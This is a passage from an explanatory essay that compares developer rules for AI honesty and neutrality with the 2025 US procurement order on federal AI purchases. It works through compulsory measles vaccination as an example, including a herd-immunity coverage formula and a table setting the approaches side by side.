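The constitution also separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which speaker and listener both know don't express the speaker's own view. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, because the essay is performative. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is asked to do. This fits the earlier distinction between asserting a harmful view and arguing for it on request.

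Anthropic lets Claude keep its opinions to itself, but calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Claude could therefore decline to say whether abortion is wrong, but it shouldn't pretend to be unsure whether the Earth is flat.

Businesses that build on Claude can switch off balanced answers, for example on a website for debate practice, but they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI's written rules are more permissive because explicit instructions can override the rule against lying, though its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. Neither company's published rules guarantee how its models behave, which is why *SpecEval* (2025) audits models against their own developers' specifications.

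### What the US government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

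The two principles roughly match the distinction between facts and values. But the order takes a side on what counts as ideology, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to. Whether employers treat identical job applications differently based on the applicant's race is a factual question that researchers can test, so a model that avoided the topic to seem neutral would break the truth-seeking principle.

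The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, so new contracts should now include the principles. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer. The order lets sellers show compliance by disclosing documents such as specifications and evaluations, which gives companies another reason to publish their rules. It doesn't specify what a model should do when a federal agency's position conflicts with the evidence, as the CDC's did on autism.

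### Should childhood vaccination be compulsory?

Measles vaccination shows how these approaches differ on a mixed question. Some of the factual parts are settled. Two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97% of cases, and the vaccine doesn't cause autism. We can also estimate how many children need it. If one case would infect $R$ other people in a population with no immunity, and the vaccine protects a share $E$ of those who receive it, outbreaks die out when

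$$\text{coverage} > \frac{1 - 1/R}{E}$$

For measles, $R$ is usually put at 12 to 18. With $E = 0.97$, the coverage needed is between 94.5% and 97.4%.

Whether compulsion achieves this is less certain. Italy made measles vaccination compulsory in 2017, and first-dose coverage rose from about 87% in 2016 to 93% in 2018. But a measles outbreak and a public campaign may explain part of the rise, and Sweden has long had high coverage without compulsion. A model's answer should be that a mandate probably helps where coverage is low and may add little where it is already high.

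The value questions include how to weigh parents' freedom against the safety of babies too young for the vaccine, and whether it is fair to keep a child out of school because of a parent's choice.

Neither main position on childhood vaccine mandates is harmful in the narrow sense. Opponents say compulsion violates a child's bodily integrity and supporters say refusal injures other children, but people seriously dispute whose rights come first, as they do with abortion. Demanding that hospitals turn away unvaccinated children in an emergency would be a harmful position, as would calling for attacks on doctors who vaccinate.

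In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of US adults said that healthy children should need vaccinations to attend public school, and 28% said that parents should be able to refuse. The approaches would probably give these answers:

| Approach | Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Should vaccination be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | Yes, as often as the public believes it | Yes in 70% of conversations, no in 28% |
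| Floor of accuracy, honesty and law | No | Facts first, then the reasonable positions |
| Support and certainty labels | No, with the number of believers given separately | Both positions, with 70% and 28% as support and no certainty figure |
| Visible disagreement | No, even if the user insists | Both positions, including the one that the user rejects |
| Model Spec | No | Both positions without a stance, with space depending partly on acceptance |
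| Claude's constitution | No, even if an official body suggests otherwise | Both positions, without Claude's own opinion by default |
| US procurement order | No, if the model follows the evidence | No built-in partisan judgment |

All of these proposals except proportional sampling give every user the same factual answer. They differ more when the user already has an opinion. If someone writes that mandates are tyranny and asks for help with a letter to a newspaper, Vishwarupe and colleagues would want the model to mention the babies a mandate might protect. Under the Model Spec, a model would mostly help with the letter, since OpenAI doesn't want it to steer users. One sentence about the opposing case seems a reasonable compromise, because the user can ignore it.

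All of the approaches would accept a letter that argues from parental freedom. They differ if the user wants the letter to say that the vaccine causes autism. Kazeev and Phan would probably have the model refuse to make that claim, because they allow it to help with persuasion but not to assert what it represents as false. Anthropic wouldn't count the letter as a lie by Claude, so Claude would have to decide based on the possible harm, for example that parents who read the letter might not vaccinate their children.

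The lawfulness condition adds a limit unrelated to opinions. A model that meets it can help a parent campaign to repeal a mandate, but can't help forge a medical exemption. The condition offers little protection against the demand that hospitals turn children away, because a legislature could pass such a rule and hospitals could apply it uniformly. To guard against that, a developer needs an explicit rule about basic rights, like the one OpenAI applies to slavery and genocide.
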